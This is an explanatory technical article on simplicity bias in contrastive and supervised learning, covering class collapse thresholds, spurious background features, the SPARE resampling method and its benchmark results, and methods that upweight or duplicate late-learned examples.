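The theorem holds for any fixed β between 0 and 1, so it doesn't help choose β. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* gives more specific advice for the standard contrastive losses, which are more commonly used than the spectral loss. Like Graf and colleagues' theorem, its analysis lets each training embedding lie anywhere on a sphere, so it concerns collapse on the training data.

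Under those assumptions, each class avoids collapsing to a point only if the unsupervised loss has more than a certain share of the total weight. This threshold depends on the temperature, which controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With ten classes and many examples in each, the unsupervised share must be above 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5, and above 0.804 at 0.9. At 0.1, a common choice, the formula gives a threshold far below 0.01. A β of 0.8, which leaves the unsupervised loss a share of 0.2, would therefore cause complete collapse at a temperature of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

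Avoiding complete collapse isn't enough to make the embeddings as useful as possible. The same paper reports training a ResNet-50 on 100 categories of photographs at a temperature of 0.1, then fitting linear classifiers for 11 other image datasets. Average accuracy was 68.00% with the supervised loss alone, 69.06% with the two losses weighted equally, and 63.06% with the unsupervised loss alone. Every mixture tested was within about one percentage point of the best, so the exact balance mattered much less than including some supervision.

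The paper also advises against the within-class loss that Chen, Fu and colleagues used in place of the ordinary unsupervised loss. The within-class loss pushes apart only examples of the same class, and one arrangement that minimizes it puts two dogs farther from each other than from a cat.

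## What does this say about spurious and robust features?

The 2023 theorems cover only irrelevant features, such as a background that is equally common for dogs and cats. If 95% of the dogs but only 5% of the cats in the training set are on grass, grass is a spurious feature, which predicts the class in training but not reliably elsewhere. A model that relies on it will do badly on dogs in forests. Xue and colleagues mention spurious correlations only in their discussion section, where they note that researchers have conjectured that simplicity bias may cause this harm too.

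With spurious features too, an easy feature can take the place of a harder and more useful one, but the consequences differ. If a model learns an irrelevant background instead of the class feature, it does badly on all animals, so an ordinary test reveals the problem. A model that relies on a spurious background can be right about most animals but wrong about nearly all of those with an unusual background for their class. Researchers therefore measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature that the model handles worst.

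### A correlated background in the linear model

Xue and colleagues don't solve their equations for a correlated background, but a small case is easy to work out. Suppose there are as many dogs as cats, 95% of the dogs are on grass, 95% of the cats are in a forest, and both features have strength 1. The main directions of variation in the data are then the sum and the difference of the two features, rather than the features themselves. The variance is 1.9 along the sum direction, which has dogs on grass at one end and cats in forests at the other. It is only 0.1 along the difference direction, because the difference is zero except for dogs in forests and cats on grass.

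If an unsupervised embedding can represent only one of these, the minimum-norm minimizer keeps the first. Dogs in forests and cats on grass then both get a value of zero. A classifier using this embedding can't tell them apart, so its accuracy is at most 50% on at least one of the two groups, even though it can classify 97.5% of all the animals correctly.

A larger embedding has room for both directions, but the model learns the second slowly. With the learning rate of 0.05 used earlier, each early step multiplies the weight on the first direction by 1.38 and the weight on the second by 1.02.

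*Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for the spectral loss without assuming a linear model. Its proof treats images as points in a network, with stronger links between images that are more likely to form a matched pair. If images that share only a background have stronger links than images that share only a class, the loss favours the background direction over the class direction.

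Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) also provide some evidence from neural networks in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*. They trace the failure to early reliance on the dominant directions of the learned features. They add a penalty that pushes the embedding to vary equally in all directions, and report consistent gains in robustness with SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method. The penalty needs no labels, so it can't favour core features over spurious ones. In the example above, it would help by making the direction that separates the exceptions easier to use.

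Supervised contrastive learning should behave differently in the linear model. Most dogs are on grass, so the model starts to respond to grass early in training, just as it can to fluffiness. But the loss is lowest when all dogs, including the few in forests, have the same embedding. With enough training data, the minimum-norm minimizer therefore barely depends on the background.

Real classifiers often don't ignore the background. One likely reason is that the linear model makes the class feature too easy to learn by giving every dog exactly the same amount of it. Real dogs vary in shape, pose and size, so the background can be the cleaner signal.

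### Why a classifier relies on the cleaner feature

The BigML group included this kind of variation in a separate analysis of ordinary classifiers. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied a network with two layers and this model of the data:

x = v_c + v_s + ξ

Here v_c is the core feature of class c, v_s is a spurious feature and ξ is random noise. (The first author is Yu Yang of UCLA, not the Yang who worked with Steinhardt and Hu.)

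Their first theorem covers the start of training, when the network behaves almost like a linear model. The influence of each feature on the output then grows by a nearly constant amount per step, in proportion to:

- core feature: ‖v_c‖² × n_c/n
- spurious feature: ‖v_s‖² × (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s})/n

The lengths ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the strengths of the features. Of the n training examples, n_c belong to class c, and n_{c,s} of those also have the spurious feature. Another n_{c′,s} examples have the spurious feature but belong to the other class.

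In a dataset of 500 dogs, 475 on grass, and 500 cats, 25 on grass, the fraction is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.45 for grass, so grass gains influence faster if its squared strength is more than about 1.11 times that of the core feature. If 250 dogs and 250 cats were on grass, the fraction for grass would be zero. Early training doesn't push a classifier towards an irrelevant feature, but unsupervised contrastive training can learn one as readily as a relevant feature.

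The second theorem describes a slightly later point, when the network has found its best nearly linear solution. It depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, R = σ/‖v‖, where σ is the size of the noise in that feature's direction. For examples that follow the spurious pattern, the core feature contributes at most about

√2 × R_s/R_c

to the output, where R_s is the ratio for the spurious feature and R_c the ratio for the core feature. The labels are +1 and −1, so a correct output has a size of about 1. If the background is ten times cleaner than the animal, the animal contributes at most about 0.14.

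Yang and colleagues sometimes describe the condition as the spurious feature being less noisy, but their bound requires more than that. The bound is 1.41 when the two ratios are equal, which rules out almost nothing, and it drops below 1 only when R_s is less than about 0.7 times R_c. The theorem also requires the share of exceptions in the data to shrink as the training set grows, so it describes nearly perfect correlations.

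Both theorems cover only early training. Yang and colleagues give an informal argument for what happens later. Once the network can classify most examples correctly from the background, their loss is close to zero and there is little pressure to learn anything else about them. The network can then memorize the few exceptions, which lowers the training loss but doesn't help it classify new exceptions.

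These results can't simply extend the contrastive ones, because the assumptions are incompatible. Xue and colleagues assume far more input dimensions than training copies, while Yang and colleagues assume more training examples than input dimensions.

The two papers also measure simplicity differently. Making a feature stronger without adding noise makes it simpler by both measures. But if the feature and its noise both double, the noise-to-signal ratio stays the same while the weight needed to use the feature halves. Extra variation between examples makes a feature a noisier sign of the class, but in unsupervised contrastive learning it helps to tell images apart if augmentation preserves it.

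### SPARE: finding the exceptions early

The first theorem also suggests a remedy. If the background dominates the output early in training, dogs on grass and dogs in forests get different outputs, so a clustering algorithm can separate them without background labels.

Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, trains a network for a short time, often one or two epochs, and clusters the outputs within each class. A standard measure of how well the clusters separate determines how many there are. Training then continues with a new sampling rule, in which the chance of drawing an example is proportional to

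(1 / size of its cluster)^λ

where λ depends on how well separated the clusters are. Suppose λ is 1 and the dogs form clusters of 950 and 50. Both clusters then supply equally many training examples, so SPARE draws each dog in the small cluster 19 times as often as each dog in the large one.

Yang and colleagues tested SPARE on four image datasets. Colored MNIST pairs digits with colours, and Waterbirds pairs land and water birds with backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a second object such as a cow or a stop sign. The table gives worst-group accuracy. GDRO, in the last column, uses the group label of every training example and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

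| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival without training group labels | SPARE | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

The UrbanCars result is the most impressive, but it is also the least certain. Yang and colleagues say they calculated it by subtracting the largest drop in accuracy from the average accuracy. For SPARE, the average is 96.6% and the largest drop in a separate table is 8.9 points, which would give 87.7% rather than the reported 76.9%.

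The rivals also do much better in the group's own benchmark study. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared eight methods on five datasets and tuned each on validation data with group labels. On UrbanCars, ordinary training reached 56.8%, SPARE reached 80.5%, and the best other method that infers groups reached 78.9%. SPARE's lead over that kind of method therefore shrank from 21.1 points to 1.6, which is less than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, SPARE kept a lead of 8.1 points, though the benchmark didn't include the strongest rival from the earlier comparison.

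SPARE can also uncover correlations that nobody planted. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, Yang and colleagues inspected the early clusters and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and therefore mistook some frogs for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the affected frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. All the frog percentages in the paper are consistent with a test group of 26 images. If the group was that size, SPARE increased the number of correctly classified frogs by three.

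### When the spurious feature takes longer to learn

SPARE and similar methods rely on the network learning the spurious feature well before the core feature. To test what happens when the gap is smaller, Joshi and colleagues built two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun. The task is to recognise four kinds of place, and each image contains a generated object that serves as the spurious feature. In the fast version, recreational places usually come with a golf ball. In the slow version, they usually come with a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the network takes longer to learn that all three indicate a recreational place. In both versions, 98.5% of the training images follow the pattern.

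Ordinary training's worst-group accuracy rose from 21.9% on the fast version to 29.3% on the slow one. But SPARE's fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies, fell from 63.5% to 55.8%. EIIL, a third method that infers groups, didn't get worse, going from 64.4% to 65.9%.

In the fast version, these three methods were on average only 0.3 points behind the three that are given all the training group labels, but in the slow version they were 6.4 points behind. Joshi and colleagues found that these methods placed more of the exceptions in the majority group when the spurious feature was slow. The network was already using some of the core feature when the methods assigned groups, so its outputs no longer separated the groups clearly.

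"Slow" is relative here, because the network still learned both kinds of object before it learned the places. The study doesn't cover spurious features that are harder than the core feature.

Datasets with more groups were harder too. The average gap between overall and worst-group accuracy was at most about 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. These datasets differ in many other ways, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so the number of groups may not be the only cause.

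### Giving late-learned examples more weight

More recently, Mirzasoleiman's group has tried to reduce simplicity bias without identifying spurious features. The group starts from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a variant of gradient descent designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the transformer, the network behind language models. Under gradient descent, it learns the directions of its input data one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest variance. Early on, the weight v for a direction with variance λ grows at a rate proportional to λ²v², so halving the variance makes this phase take about four times as long. Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that SAM makes the learning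 times more even across directions.

SAM takes a lot of compute, so they looked for a way to get a similar effect with less. They trained a small language model on part of a set of 262,000 maths problems with answers and tracked its loss on each example. They then duplicated the roughly 38% of examples whose loss stayed high and fine-tuned larger models on the resulting dataset. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, alongside controls where they duplicated the same number of random or easy examples instead.

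| Model | Original data | Random copies | Easy copies | Hard copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | not reported | not reported | 20.5% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| Phi-2 | 56.5% | not reported | not reported | 58.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18% is the relative improvement for Gemma, or 3.2 percentage points. The controls make it unlikely that longer training alone explains the gains. But the theorem is about SAM, and the claim that duplicating hard examples has the same effect is based on a simulation and these results.

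A drawback of duplication is that it also repeats the accidental details of each example. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, proved that a small image network learns an image's noise k times as strongly early in training if the training set contains k copies of that image. They therefore used an image generator to add noise to each late-learned image and then remove it, which produces a variant with the same main features but different details.

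On CIFAR-10, using each late-learned image more than twice made the classifier worse, while adding synthetic variants kept improving it up to a factor of five. Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 2.8 percentage points from augmenting 30–40% of the training images. One network, a ConvNeXt, improved more. Its CIFAR-10 error fell from 37.33% to 27.40%, but the starting error was high for that dataset.

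Neither paper's main experiments measure worst-group accuracy, so the gains don't show that the models rely less on spurious features. The approach should help if late-learned examples are mostly exceptions to a spurious pattern, as the dogs in forests would be. But an example can also be learned late because it is mislabeled, or because its only useful feature is a complicated spurious one. Giving such examples more weight could do harm.

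The learning rate also affects how strongly gradient descent favours the easier feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that larger learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations and improve their use of core features. The paper links this to confident mistakes on examples that break the spurious pattern. These mistakes have a high loss, which may give those examples more influence over later updates. If so, a larger learning rate would partly do what SPARE does by resampling, without having to find those examples first.
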